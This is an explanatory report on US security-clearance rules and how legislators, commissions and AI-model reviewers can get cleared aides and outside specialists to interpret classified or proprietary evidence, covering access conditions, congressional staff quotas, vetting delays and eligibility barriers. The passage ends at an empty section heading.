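# Clearing aides and technical experts to help overseers interpret secret evidence

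## What it means to clear someone to see secret evidence

A security clearance is a government's finding, after a background check, that a person is trustworthy enough to receive classified information. A senator overseeing a secret missile interceptor programme may be entitled to read a test report but not know enough physics to tell whether it supports the agency's claims about the interceptor. Someone else could explain the report to her, but that person may be refused access to it under separate rules.

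American rules openly provide for this outcome. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classification across the US government, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, may inspect even the most tightly held programmes. But an agency head can limit that access to the director and one other employee, and for programmes that are "extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable" to the director alone. The director then has the evidence and no colleague to ask about it. (The order is old but current: ISOO (2026) was still issuing procedures under it in August 2026.)

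An overseer is a legislator, judge, inspector or regulator whose duty is to check an executive body or a company. The ISOO director is one example. An aide is someone the overseer, or the overseer's committee, employs. An outside specialist is an expert who comes in to interpret evidence but is not on the permanent staff. They want to see sensitive evidence, meaning material whose disclosure is restricted because it is classified, a trade secret, or dangerous in itself. A gatekeeper is anyone who can refuse a named person access to that evidence, and there is usually more than one.

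### Levels and compartments

Classified information in the United States has three levels, based on the harm an official expects from a leak. Leaking Confidential information could damage national security, leaking Secret information could damage it seriously, and leaking Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. The originating agency, which produced or classified the information, chooses the level. Different agencies may put different types of information at the same level, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Security Clearance Process* (2023).

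Two further categories restrict access more tightly. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence, typically about sources and methods, that people need separate approval to see, in addition to a clearance. A special access programme is a classified programme with stricter access rules than its classification level normally requires. The only officials who can create one are the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of defense, state, homeland security and energy, and the principal deputies of these six. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal eligibility criteria would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access "reasonably small".

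SCI and special access programmes restrict access to particular bodies of material; they are not levels above Top Secret. The Congressional Research Service notes that some special access programmes may be classified at the Secret level. A person with a Top Secret clearance can therefore lack access to a programme whose documents carry a lower marking than her clearance. Nuclear-weapons information labelled Restricted Data is handled separately, under the Atomic Energy Act rather than the executive order.

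### The three conditions of access

Section 4.1 of the order allows a person access only if an agency head or the agency head's designee has found the person eligible, the person has signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and the person has a need-to-know. In ordinary speech, "clearance" covers all three conditions, but strictly it means only the eligibility.

Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. Suppose an aide signed her agreement years ago and still needs a file for her work. If the automated record checks now run on clearance holders turn up debts she never reported, and the agency withdraws her eligibility, she loses access to the file. An academic may pass the background check, and everyone may agree that the committee needs his help, but he won't get access if he refuses to sign the agreement because it would oblige him to submit later writing for government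 review.

Lack of need-to-know is the least visible of these failures and probably the most common. About 4.2 million people held American clearances in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, including people whom an agency had found eligible but who had no current need to see anything secret. A clearance did not entitle them to read every document at their level, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's 2019 commentary *Who Gets Access?* observes that people often overlook the need-to-know requirement.

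The Obama administration defined need-to-know as a determination, made within the executive branch, that a person requires "specific classified information" in order to "perform or assist in" a lawful and authorised governmental function. On any natural reading, "assist in" covers someone who explains a document to an overseer. But the executive branch makes the determination and is also the branch under scrutiny, which leads to disputes. An older order on employees, *Access to Classified Information* (Executive Order 12968, 1995), adds that the need must be demonstrated, so it is not enough that nobody has objected.

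Agencies can waive the need-to-know requirement only for historical researchers, former presidents and vice presidents, and former holders of senior policy posts. The originating agency must find in writing that access is consistent with national security. Overseers' experts are not eligible, so a physicist advising the missile programme's overseers could not get a waiver, even though a historian of the programme in principle could.

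### From nomination to read-in

Nobody can apply for a clearance without a sponsor to start the process. For an executive-branch employee or a contractor, the sponsor is a federal agency, which must establish that the job requires access before any vetting begins. Need is therefore considered in general terms before vetting, and again for each item the person later asks to see.

In Congress, overseers nominate their own aides for clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a member of the House or Senate nominates a personal aide, and a committee chair nominates a committee aide. House members send their requests to the Sergeant at Arms, and senators send theirs to the Director of Senate Security. Both chambers limit how many personal aides each member may have cleared. The same procedures apply to consultants in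 both chambers and to fellows and contractors in the House, so an outside specialist working for a committee needs the chair's nomination, much as a permanent aide does.

The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about her life, and an investigator checks it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations. At least 21 agencies, including the CIA, have authority to do some or all of their own.

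An adjudicator reads the investigator's file and decides whether the person is eligible for a clearance. Adjudicators must be federal employees, not contractors, and they generally work for the sponsoring agency. They apply 13 guidelines, covering matters such as foreign influence, personal finances, drug use and outside activities. A concern under one guideline does not necessarily disqualify the person, because the adjudicator also weighs how recent the conduct was and what mitigates it. The whole process commonly takes months.

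Tricia Newbold, who worked on White House security clearances, told House committee staff in 2019 that officials had reversed at least 25 denials, often without recording why. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which recounts her claims, treats them as allegations. If they are accurate, superiors can overrule adjudicators, eligibility is less purely a technical finding than the guidelines suggest, and a well-placed patron can affect the outcome.

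An eligible candidate still depends on the originating agency for access. If the material is SCI or belongs to a special access programme, those responsible for it must approve her separately and read her in, which means briefing her on what the material is and how to protect it, and having her sign an undertaking. The requirements for ordinary classified documents are lighter, but congressional aides still have to attend a security briefing before they see any. Senate aides also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and everyone in the House, including members, swears an oath of secrecy.

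The originating agency can also control documents after sharing them. By default, an agency that receives a classified document can pass it to another agency without asking, provided that the recipients meet the three conditions. But the originating agency can mark the document as needing its prior authorisation. An official at the receiving agency then cannot show it to a cleared expert without that authorisation.

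### Why members of Congress need no clearance

Members of Congress go through none of this vetting. The Constitution lists the qualifications for their office, and requiring a clearance would in effect add another, which would take a constitutional amendment. A statute also exempts them, along with the president, the vice president, Supreme Court justices and the federal judges whom the president appoints. By tradition, holding their office counts as proof that they are trustworthy.

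Their staff hold no constitutional office, so the argument does not apply to them. Statutes, congressional rules and court procedures require them to have clearances before they see classified material. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance applications, likewise need no clearance, but all of the court's staff do.

The exemption is useful in practice because an agency that could fail a senator on a background check would have a say in who oversees it. But executive agencies can still fail her aides and any specialist she brings in. She therefore loses much of the exemption's protection when she depends on someone else to tell her what the evidence means, though this hardly matters for subjects she understands herself.

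The exemption also covers only eligibility. Members must still have a need to know, and the Congressional Research Service cites ISOO guidance that they have no inherent right to all classified information. Agencies give them what the legislature's work requires, for instance by briefing the committee that oversees a programme. A senator on the agriculture committee who asks about a spy satellite can expect a refusal, even if no one doubts that she is trustworthy.

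### Three grounds of secrecy

The evidence discussed so far is secret because a government classified it. Evidence can also be secret because it contains trade secrets, or because publishing it would be dangerous, whoever owns it. People confuse these grounds, which causes problems because a permission that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

Access to classified evidence requires the government's permission, in the form of the three conditions, while access to a trade secret requires the owner's permission. The owner usually gives it through a contract that sets who may look, at what, where and for what purpose. A security clearance alone does not give access to trade secrets, but an overseer with the legal power to compel disclosure does not need the owner's consent. The owner is also not always free to agree. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal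 Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) describes a November 2026 order under which federal contractors must tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and must withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency deems privileged.

The rules on who may see secret evidence are least settled for evidence that is dangerous to publish, such as a method for making a pathogen more transmissible or working code that exploits an unpatched flaw in widely used software. Some of this evidence is classified. Much of it cannot be, either because the government does not control it or because it is basic research with no clear link to national security, which Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify. No similar set of rules covers all of the remaining material. Whoever holds it gives permission by judging that the recipient has a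 good reason to see it and can store it safely.

AI evidence can fall under all three. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine an AI model's behaviour. An evaluation log records a test of a model: the prompts, the outputs, the actions the model took with software tools, the settings and the scores. A company's weights are normally a trade secret and not classified, because the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trained for a defence agency could be classified.

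Logs are more complicated because a single file can hold several kinds of secrets. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, AI companies may volunteer their most capable models for government testing before release. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, that access comes with conditions on confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property, as one would expect for a trade secret. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the process for measuring the models' hacking abilities is to be classified. A log from such a test could contain classified test questions, a company's proprietary model settings and a working cyberattack. To read it, a specialist would need a clearance and the company's agreement, and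 someone would have to trust her with the attack.

### The physicist and the annex

A hypothetical case illustrates the definitions. A physicist has held a Top Secret clearance throughout twenty years of radar research. A Senate committee hires her as a consultant to study the tests of a missile interceptor. The agency shows her forty documents but withholds one more, an annex of raw sensor readings.

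She is as eligible as she was that morning, and her nondisclosure agreement is still in force. An official may have decided that the committee can do its work from the summary, in which case she lacks a need-to-know for the annex. The forty documents she has already read don't help her, because need-to-know applies to specific information. The annex might instead belong to a special access programme that nobody has read her into. Or a second agency might have supplied it and marked it as needing prior authorisation, so the official who turned her down had no choice. It might even be unclassified, and secret only because it would reveal the design of a contractor's sensor.

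These refusals look the same to her but call for different responses. Depending on the refusal, she could argue that the summary leaves out what the committee has to check, or the committee could ask for a read-in, write to the second agency, or negotiate with the contractor. A higher clearance wouldn't help with any of them, and Top Secret is already the highest level. An appeal wouldn't help either, because agencies hear appeals from people who have lost a clearance or failed to get one, and she still has hers.

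The committee's chair may well get to read the annex, since he needs no clearance and the agency may accept that overseeing the interceptor is his job. But he would have to interpret several hundred pages of sensor readings without the physicist's help.

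## Which aides may accompany a legislator

A committee chair who cannot bring a physicist can still turn to his staff. Few congressional aides could interpret raw sensor readings, but much of the help a legislator needs from them does not require knowledge of physics.

Most obviously, an aide can read the thousand pages on an interceptor that a senator busy with votes, hearings and constituents won't get through, and find the thirty that matter. In testimony to the House, Smithberger (2020) said that members largely rely on their personal staff to "sift through reams of information" and brief them on it. An aide who stays with a subject also remembers it, so she may notice that last year's briefing listed four failed tests and this year's lists three. She can check a briefing against the budget request or an inspector general's report, draft questions, and follow up to get answers. In earlier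 testimony, Smithberger (2018) argued that cleared aides can press intelligence agencies on the hard questions.

An aide can do little of this for evidence she isn't allowed to see. If the failed tests appear only in a secret report, she can't compare the two counts, and the senator who has read the report can't lawfully tell her what was in it.

### Whose aide it is

A personal aide works for one legislator, who can hire and fire her. A committee aide works for the committee's chair or for its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Most legislators on a committee hold neither position, so they employ none of its staff.

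Just Security, an online forum on national security law, argued in 2019 that this gives committee aides an "inherent conflict of interest", however professional they are. A junior member of the House intelligence committee may suspect that her chair has been too easy on the CIA, but the only aides who can read the evidence with her work for the chair or the ranking member. She can ask them what is in a document, but she would be unwise to ask whether their boss missed something. However, a committee aide may well know the subject better than a personal aide, because she can work on it full-time while a personal aide also covers subjects such as farm policy and veterans' benefits.

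As a compromise, the Senate intelligence committee lets each member hire and fire a "designee" whom the committee pays. Designees hold a Top Secret clearance with eligibility for sensitive compartmented information (TS/SCI). The House intelligence committee has no equivalent, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, a 2020 guide from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

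Senators on other committees have a weaker version of this by law. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance to Senators with committee memberships by employees in office of Senator*, an aide designated by a senator for committee work gets the same privileges as the committee's professional staff, including access to all its sessions and files. But the committee may limit each senator to one such aide at a time and may require a clearance for classified material. A senator's ability to use this right for secret evidence therefore depends on how many of her aides can get clearances, and at what level.

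### The quotas

A House member may have no more than two cleared personal aides. The Congressional Research Service, which set out both chambers' rules in May 2026, reports that these aides may not hold access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The House counts an aide shared with a committee as personal staff, so she can't hold SCI access either. The House also gives no interim clearances, which let someone start work before the investigation is finished. A House term lasts two years, so a new member's aide may spend a good part of it waiting. A retiring member can't get anyone new cleared in her last year.

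The ban on SCI access applies even to aides who already have that access through another job. The American Governance Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants the ban lifted, points to aides who earned TS/SCI clearances in earlier government service or hold them as military reservists. A reservist may read compartmented intelligence on weekend duty, then be barred from a briefing on the same subject when she returns to her job with a member of Congress.

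Senators may have more cleared staff than House members. Each senator may have two cleared aides, a cleared system administrator, and one fellow or detailee on loan from an executive agency who holds that agency's clearance. Senators on Armed Services, Foreign Relations or Homeland Security, or on the appropriations subcommittees for defence or foreign operations, may have a third cleared aide. Any senator can ask the majority or minority leader to waive the limits. Without a waiver, a senator on Armed Services can have five cleared people in her office, compared with two for a House member on the equivalent committee.

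Neither chamber publishes a fixed quota of clearances for committees. The chair decides which positions need a clearance and nominates the candidates. In the House, a candidate must also be on the sponsoring committee's payroll. Other committee members can lobby for a particular expert but can't sponsor one through the committee themselves.

Committees can also decide how much personal aides can help with classified material. The House Armed Services Committee lets one personal aide of each committee member, plus an alternate, see its classified holdings if they have Top Secret clearances and a need-to-know. These aides can help with a Top Secret report on a missile, but not with the intercepted communications that explain why the missile is needed if those are Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI).

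### The 1978 agreement

The distinction between personal and committee aides dates from at least the late 1970s, when Congress had begun to oversee the intelligence agencies seriously. By 1978, 431 people working for Congress had access to compartmented intelligence, and another 591 had Secret or Top Secret clearances. POGO takes these figures from correspondence of the time. They include staff of support bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

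Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, thought too many aides had compartmented access and wrote to Tip O'Neill, the Speaker of the House. They agreed on a quota for each committee. Turner told O'Neill that he had "reaffirmed" the existing policy of denying such access to members' personal aides. He made one exception, for selected aides to the leaders of the two chambers, because the leaders "receive sensitive intelligence on a regular basis and require staff assistance".

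Just Security, which published the passage, points out that Turner's reason applies equally to every member of the House intelligence committee. It is hard to see a principle that would separate the leaders from the committee's members, but a wish to limit numbers would, since there are only a handful of leaders and Turner was trying to reduce the total.

The executive branch was also supposed to cut back on clearances. During the negotiations, the CIA's director of security wrote that it had to "set an example" before it could insist on cuts in Congress. By October 2017, however, 1,194,962 federal employees and contractors had access to Top Secret information. House members' personal aides could not see SCI, although tens of thousands of foreigners, including politicians, could see some of it through the 1946 UKUSA agreement, under which the United States and close allies share intelligence.

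The most recent detailed count for the Senate dates from April 2019. The Senate then had 637 cleared staff, of whom 284 held TS/SCI clearances and 353 held Secret or Top Secret clearances. Only 37 of the 100 senators had someone on their staff who could see SCI. The earlier figure of 431 covers both chambers and the support bodies, so the difference between it and 284 does not indicate a decline. In early 2020 there was no public count for the House.

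### SCI for one aide per senator

Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut spent several years trying to raise the figure of 37. According to the appendix to POGO's primer (2020), he offered and then withdrew an amendment to the 2020 spending bill for Congress that would have let each senator on a committee that oversees secret programmes have one personal aide eligible for SCI. After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, some senators wanted to bring an aide to briefings on such events. Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push* describes Murphy gathering support for a broader version, covering one aide for every senator, despite opposition from Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader.

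McConnell's party lost its majority a year later. On 16 November 2021 his successor as majority leader, Chuck Schumer, told Democratic senators at a lunch that each senator could now have one aide with a TS/SCI clearance. The Hill's *Senators' personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021), citing Politico, reports that he said this clearance would be in addition to existing allocations.

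It is not clear whether this became a working rule. First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) treated it as settled, but a trade journalist writing the next day described a policy that senators were "looking to change". The Congressional Research Service doesn't mention it in 2026, but its account of the Senate relies on a security manual last revised in November 2020, a year before Schumer spoke, so the omission is weak evidence that nothing changed. In March 2026 the American Governance Institute wrote in the present tense that the Senate permits each senator one aide with TS/SCI clearance, and asked the House to copy the arrangement.

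The change was very probably adopted and was still in force this spring. The Institute campaigns on the subject, but it made the claim to appropriators, who could easily have checked it with Senate colleagues. A current edition of the Senate manual would settle the matter. Even if the rule stands, not all 100 senators may have a TS/SCI aide, since each has to nominate someone and that person has to be cleared.

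### The case for clearing more aides

The live dispute is now about the House, where eight Democrats on the intelligence committee began asking for SCI-cleared personal aides in 2016. Adam Schiff, who became the committee's chair in 2019, called the idea appealing, but the House still bars such aides. The advocates' argument has four premises:

1. Every member has to make decisions about classified matters.
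2. Members can't master those matters without staff.
3. The aides who already have clearances don't meet the need.
4. Clearing one more aide per member would cost little and add little risk.

The first premise is true in the sense that all members vote on defence and intelligence budgets. That may not matter much, because committee staff do the vast majority of classified work, and on only a handful of committees, as Sean Bigley, a lawyer who specialises in clearances, understood it. A member of the agriculture committee may vote on a spy satellite once a year and be content to follow colleagues who have studied it. The premise is much stronger for members of the intelligence, armed services and defence appropriations panels, which is why some proposals are limited to those panels.

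The least contested of the four points is that members need staff to master the material. Issue One, another advocacy group, claims that the amount of TS/SCI information tripled between 2007 and 2017. If that is roughly right, the amount members had to read grew much faster than the time they had to read it.

The claim that existing aides don't meet the need rests partly on whom they are loyal to and partly on how many there are. The argument from numbers was a good one in the Senate in 2019, when 63 senators had no aide who could accompany them. House members have two aides each with Top Secret clearance, but neither can attend a briefing held at the SCI level. The chair's aides can attend, which weakens the argument for anyone who trusts committee staff, but a member who disagrees with her chair still has no aide there to rely on.

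The advocates have the better evidence on cost. POGO's *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs* reports that the Congressional Budget Office found a similar Senate amendment would have "no budgetary impact", and the agency that grants a congressional clearance pays for it. The American Governance Institute adds that investigators do the same work for a Top Secret clearance as for TS/SCI, so upgrading an aide who would be vetted anyway adds no processing cost.

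The main objection to clearing more aides is that it would lead to more leaks. When the Senate change was announced, Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, said that congressional staff "have already been a source of leaks in the past", but she gave no cases. The objection also came up inside the Pentagon in 2021, when the department let certain people into its special access programmes without the usual prescreening questionnaire. The Washington Times (2021) quoted a Pentagon official who said the change could be "devastating" to the protection of those programmes. The people exempted included professional staff of the defence and intelligence committees, but also members of Congress, political appointees and senior White House officials. The official was objecting to lighter screening for this mixed group, which does not show that a fully vetted aide is a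 danger.

Advocates reply that an aide eligible for SCI would still have to meet the other conditions of access, and POGO's proposal leaves the need-to-know decision with the body that holds the information, though who should make that decision is also disputed. This is a good answer to the fear that hundreds of aides would have unrestricted access to intelligence archives, but a weaker one to the fear that an aide with a valid need-to-know will tell a reporter what she learned.

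They also point out that one aide for each of the 435 House members would add about one person for every 2,700 who had Top Secret access in 2017. That is a small increase in the number of people with access, but an aide who follows a dozen programmes poses a greater risk than a technician who maintains one satellite, because she sees more and her job brings her into contact with journalists.

Vetting gives someone a chance to catch a problem with an aide, but the legislator she works for isn't vetted. When Representative Steve Buyer proposed making members of two House committees obtain clearances, he cited Randy Cunningham, a member of both who had been convicted of taking bribes. Cunningham's case weakens the assumption that legislators can safely receive secrets and that the main risk is their staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members*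 noted that Buyer's plan would have subordinated election to "the vagaries of the security clearance process".

Neither side has offered much evidence about how often aides leak. Senate personal offices gained SCI places after 2021 and House personal offices did not, so investigators could test the question better by comparing confirmed leaks from the two before and after the change. Some legislators would rather train people than exclude them. Congress.wiki's *STOP Resolution* (2026) summarises a proposal by Representative Pat Fallon to require House members and staff with classified access to take counterintelligence training in every Congress. The American Governance Institute wants similar training for aides with TS/SCI clearance. Training seems the right remedy for carelessness, though it would do little about an aide who leaks on purpose.

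### When the legislator goes in alone

A legislator sometimes can't bring even a cleared aide. In some situations, the law lets the president limit notice of a covert operation to the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. By custom, agencies may limit other especially sensitive intelligence to the four committee leaders.

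All eight belong to the groups best supplied with SCI-cleared staff, because Turner's exception covered the leaders and the committees have their own cleared staff, so extra clearances would not help them. An aide can help only if the briefers let the aide into the room or allow the legislator to consult one afterwards. In a 2003 letter about a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller complained that he could not consult his staff.

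Legislators also restrict each other's access to secret files. A House member who isn't on the intelligence committee must ask its chair for access to the committee's files. After consulting the ranking member, the chair may refuse, offer a briefing instead of the documents, or allow partial or full access. The committee also sets the rules on whether the member may bring a cleared aide or take notes, and the executive branch can ask it to restrict access further.

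Under the strictest conditions, legislators can bring no aides. When the CIA invited two Republican House members, Anna Paulina Luna and Eric Burlison, to its headquarters in May 2026, they had to give up their phones and could bring no aides, notepads or recording devices, according to Blaze Media (2026). Both had demanded the return of 40 boxes of files on the Kennedy assassination and on MK-Ultra, the CIA's Cold War mind-control experiments. The day before the visit, James Erdman, a CIA officer, had told a Senate committee under subpoena that the agency took back the files, which the director of national intelligence had been preparing for release. The Blaze Media account is an excerpt from a book by Kent Heckenlively, a critic of the intelligence agencies who interviewed both members, so it gives mainly their side.

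The agency's archivist told them that the CIA had not taken any documents back. The archivist said the CIA had handed over about 300 boxes, 42 more were still being processed elsewhere, and another 11 would never go to the director because they contained tradecraft secrets. Burlison left without a clear answer on what was in the 42 boxes or whether the CIA had pulled them before the director's staff could review them.

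An aide with the hearing transcript might have asked whether Erdman's 40 boxes were among the archivist's 42. The members may have asked this themselves, but they left the room without notes to compare with the agency's next statement. They had only what they could write down from memory afterward.

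## How long vetting takes and whom it excludes

Even an overseer who could bring in anyone would have to wait while an agency vetted the person. Some candidates would fail the vetting, and others couldn't apply at all, however much they knew.

### How long a Top Secret case takes

The fastest 90 per cent of initial Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days in early 2025, 92 days longer than the goal of 114, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The average had risen since fiscal year 2022, and agencies had not met their goals for the investigation stage since 2021.

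The 206-day average runs from when an agency begins collecting information from the candidate to when it records the adjudicator's decision. An overseer waits longer because she first has to find an expert and a sponsor, and if the evidence is compartmented, someone has to approve the expert again and read them in. The average also leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, under a convention Congress established in 2004.

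Later official figures are better. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reforms, reports figures for "high risk" cases, which include Top Secret clearances. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the average rose to 220 days in the summer of 2025 and then fell to 148 in the first quarter of 2026. The council expected little change in the following quarter, and its target is now 75 days.

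Contractors seem to wait longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret cases in the defence industry at the end of 2025. The latest industry figure, also reported by ClearanceJobs, is 243 days. An outside specialist from a company or university may well work under contract, and the industry figures would then probably be a better guide to her wait than the government-wide ones.

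| Top Secret cases | Period | Cases averaged | Days | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-wide | January–March 2025 | Fastest 90% | 206 | Czyz |
| Government-wide (all high-risk cases) | January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Defence industry | October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 | ClearanceJobs |
| Defence industry | Mid-2026 | All | 243 | ClearanceJobs |

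The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the investigations, changed its method between the last two rows and now averages every case, including the slowest. The 16-day difference between those rows therefore doesn't show that contractors' waits grew by that much.

In December 2025, GAO found that much of the data reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took. When it examined seven agencies' records for one quarter of 2024, 86 per cent of the timeliness data was inaccurate or incomplete. The 148-day figure is more recent and may not have the same errors.

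### Where the days go

For a contractor's Top Secret case, the 243 days divide into 20 for completing and submitting the questionnaire, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. Adjudication takes longer than the investigation, even though adjudicators mostly read a file that investigators have already assembled.

This conflicts with the Performance Accountability Council's government-wide *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which calls investigation the longest phase. Both accounts may be right, since they cover different groups of people. DCSA's investigators have become faster, and their average for the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. Meanwhile, adjudication of contractors' cases was slowing down. The queue may have moved from the investigators to the adjudicators,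 in which case hiring more investigators would do little to shorten a contractor's wait.

The backlog also fell, from about 259,000 pending cases at DCSA in the summer of 2024 to about 101,000 in March 2026. The Performance Accountability Council reported at the time that the agency expected to get below 100,000 by the end of September, but the backlog rose in the next quarter, to 121,000 according to the council's main report and to more than 152,000 according to its supplement. The council doesn't explain the difference.

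Much of the increase came from people who already had clearances. An investigator has to follow up when automated checks on them find something worrying, and pending cases of this kind rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The military and other agencies also sent in more new requests. The council treats the backlog as an early sign of future waiting times, so the 148-day average may rise.

The council now counts all cases, so we can estimate how long the slowest tenth, which the old measure left out, took. In the spring of 2026, high-risk investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1, or about 217 days. That figure covers only the investigation, not the adjudication that follows. A specialist with a complicated life abroad is more likely than most to be in that tenth.

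### A 30-day review

Executive Order 14409 sets a window of up to 30 days for the government to review an AI model. If an agency nominates a machine-learning specialist on the first day and vetting takes 206 days, her clearance will arrive 176 days after the review window closes. At the early-2026 average of 148 days, it would arrive 118 days late. It would still be 84 days late if agencies met their old goal of 114 days, and 45 days late if they met the current target of 75.

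Even the faster vetting the government is aiming for therefore doesn't solve the problem. For the specialist to be ready on the first day, someone would have had to nominate her nearly seven months earlier, possibly before the company had finished training the model. If the company agreed, she could start sooner on any unclassified logs, but until she was cleared she couldn't help with the classified part of the review, and the people who could see it might not be able to interpret it.

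It is harder to say how long congressional aides wait. POGO found in 2020 that there was no public data on this, and the council's quarterly figures, which come from executive agencies, don't give a separate number for Congress. House appropriators had asked the Sergeant at Arms for an unclassified report on the subject in each of the following two years. Executive agencies also vet congressional aides, so aides probably wait roughly as long as executive branch applicants. In 2020 neither the Senate nor the House gave interim clearances, which made the wait worse, and a House nominee had up to 30 days just to complete the paperwork.

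### The 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission, the best-known inquiry whose members complained about slow clearances, had far more than 30 days to do its work. Congress created it in late November 2002 to investigate the attacks, and its report was due by 27 May 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Attack Investigators Complain About Hindrances* describes members complaining for months after the commission began that they were getting clearances and access to the classified records of an earlier congressional inquiry too slowly. Some of the ten commissioners had to wait even though they had held clearances before.

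Kean and Hamilton (2003) wrote in *First Interim Report* on 8 July 2003 that the commission's staff "now has the necessary security clearances". By then the commission had used more than seven of its eighteen months, even though the administration had expedited the vetting. Vetting would probably take longer for an inquiry without the president's public backing.

Agencies' delays in producing documents were probably a bigger problem for the commission than clearances. The same report, by the commission's chair and vice chair, puts most of the blame for the threatened timetable on these delays. The Defense Department, for example, had not answered requests about the air defence command. Congress eventually gave the commission two more months. Nobody has shown how much of that extension, if any, it would have needed if everyone had had a clearance at the start.

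The Afghanistan War Commission is a more recent but weaker example. Military Times' *Afghanistan War Commission seeks better resources for daunting task* (2024) reports the commission's warning that its August 2026 deadline was at risk. The commission's spokesman wouldn't say how many commissioners and staff still needed clearances. Clearances may have contributed to the delay, but the warning concerned an unresolved issue with the Defense Department and doesn't show that they did.

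Uncleared staff on an eighteen-month inquiry can start with public records and interviews and catch up on the secret evidence once they are cleared, but a month-long review leaves no time for this.

### Foreign ties, money and drugs

Some specialists wait for clearance and are then denied it. The 1995 order on access, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires honesty, discretion, sound judgment and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so a good candidate can be turned down because nobody could establish the facts.

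For machine-learning researchers, the foreign-influence guideline is likely to matter most. One might have grown up in Shanghai and become an American citizen, but still have parents there and write papers with people she knew at university there. The adjudicator would want to know how close she is to her parents, whether the Chinese government could put pressure on her through them, and who paid for the joint research. He would worry much less if her parents and co-authors were in Toronto. He could have these concerns without thinking she is disloyal, because even an entirely loyal person can be open to blackmail.

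Ordinary debt can make someone vulnerable to a bribe, but it is perhaps less of a problem in a well-paid field. A researcher is more likely to have trouble over where her money comes from. Shares in a start-up with foreign investors, or a paid position at a foreign university, would raise questions about foreign influence as well as her finances.

Drug use is the concern that lessens most with time, especially if it was infrequent and the candidate has stopped. Federal law applies, so a researcher in California can't rely on the state's tolerance of cannabis. Leaving drug use off the form may hurt her more than the drug use itself, because lying on the questionnaire counts against her honesty.

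It isn't clear how many machine-learning researchers are denied clearance on these grounds. POGO notes that a law enacted with the 2020 defence bill ended public reporting of adjudication results. The guidelines could also discourage researchers from applying if they can earn a good salary without listing their relatives and foreign friends for an investigator.

### Citizenship and birthplace

The 1995 order usually excludes non-citizens before the guidelines apply, because it limits eligibility to American citizens. Section 2.6 makes an exception for foreigners with special expertise. An agency may give them limited access for a particular project if it has compelling reasons and investigators can properly examine the last ten years of their lives. The agency head or a designated senior official can permit exceptions to these conditions.

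A leading expert on AI evaluations who isn't a U.S. citizen would have little difficulty showing the "special expertise" that section 2.6 of Executive Order 12968 requires for limited access to classified information. She could still be refused, because investigators must also be able to examine the past ten years of her life. If she is 29 and came to the United States at 24, they have to cover five years somewhere else, and some governments won't help them. The order also caps her access at the level of information that the United States could release to her country of citizenship. A British researcher might therefore get useful access, while a Chinese or Iranian researcher with the same skills would get little or none.

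The agency decides whether its reasons are compelling. If the agency is itself under review, it has an obvious motive to decide that they are not.

Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, but counting them would overstate the effect of the citizenship rule, because naturalised citizens meet it. The rule does exclude permanent residents, however long they have lived in the country. Figures based on where researchers took their first degrees are an even less direct measure of citizenship, since Americans study abroad and foreigners study in the United States.

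A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers, of whom 60 were born abroad and 25 of those 60 have become citizens. Sixty-five researchers meet the citizenship rule and 35 need the section 2.6 exception, so counting only the 40 born in the country would understate how many are eligible. Birthplace can still affect how long vetting takes, because many of the 25 will have parents or siblings abroad and face longer investigations. An overseer might find that not many more than 40 of the 65 could be cleared within a year.

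The 35 non-citizens may include the people who know most about the evidence. If only foreign nationals have built a certain kind of test, it helps little that most of their colleagues are eligible for clearance.

### Remedies and their costs

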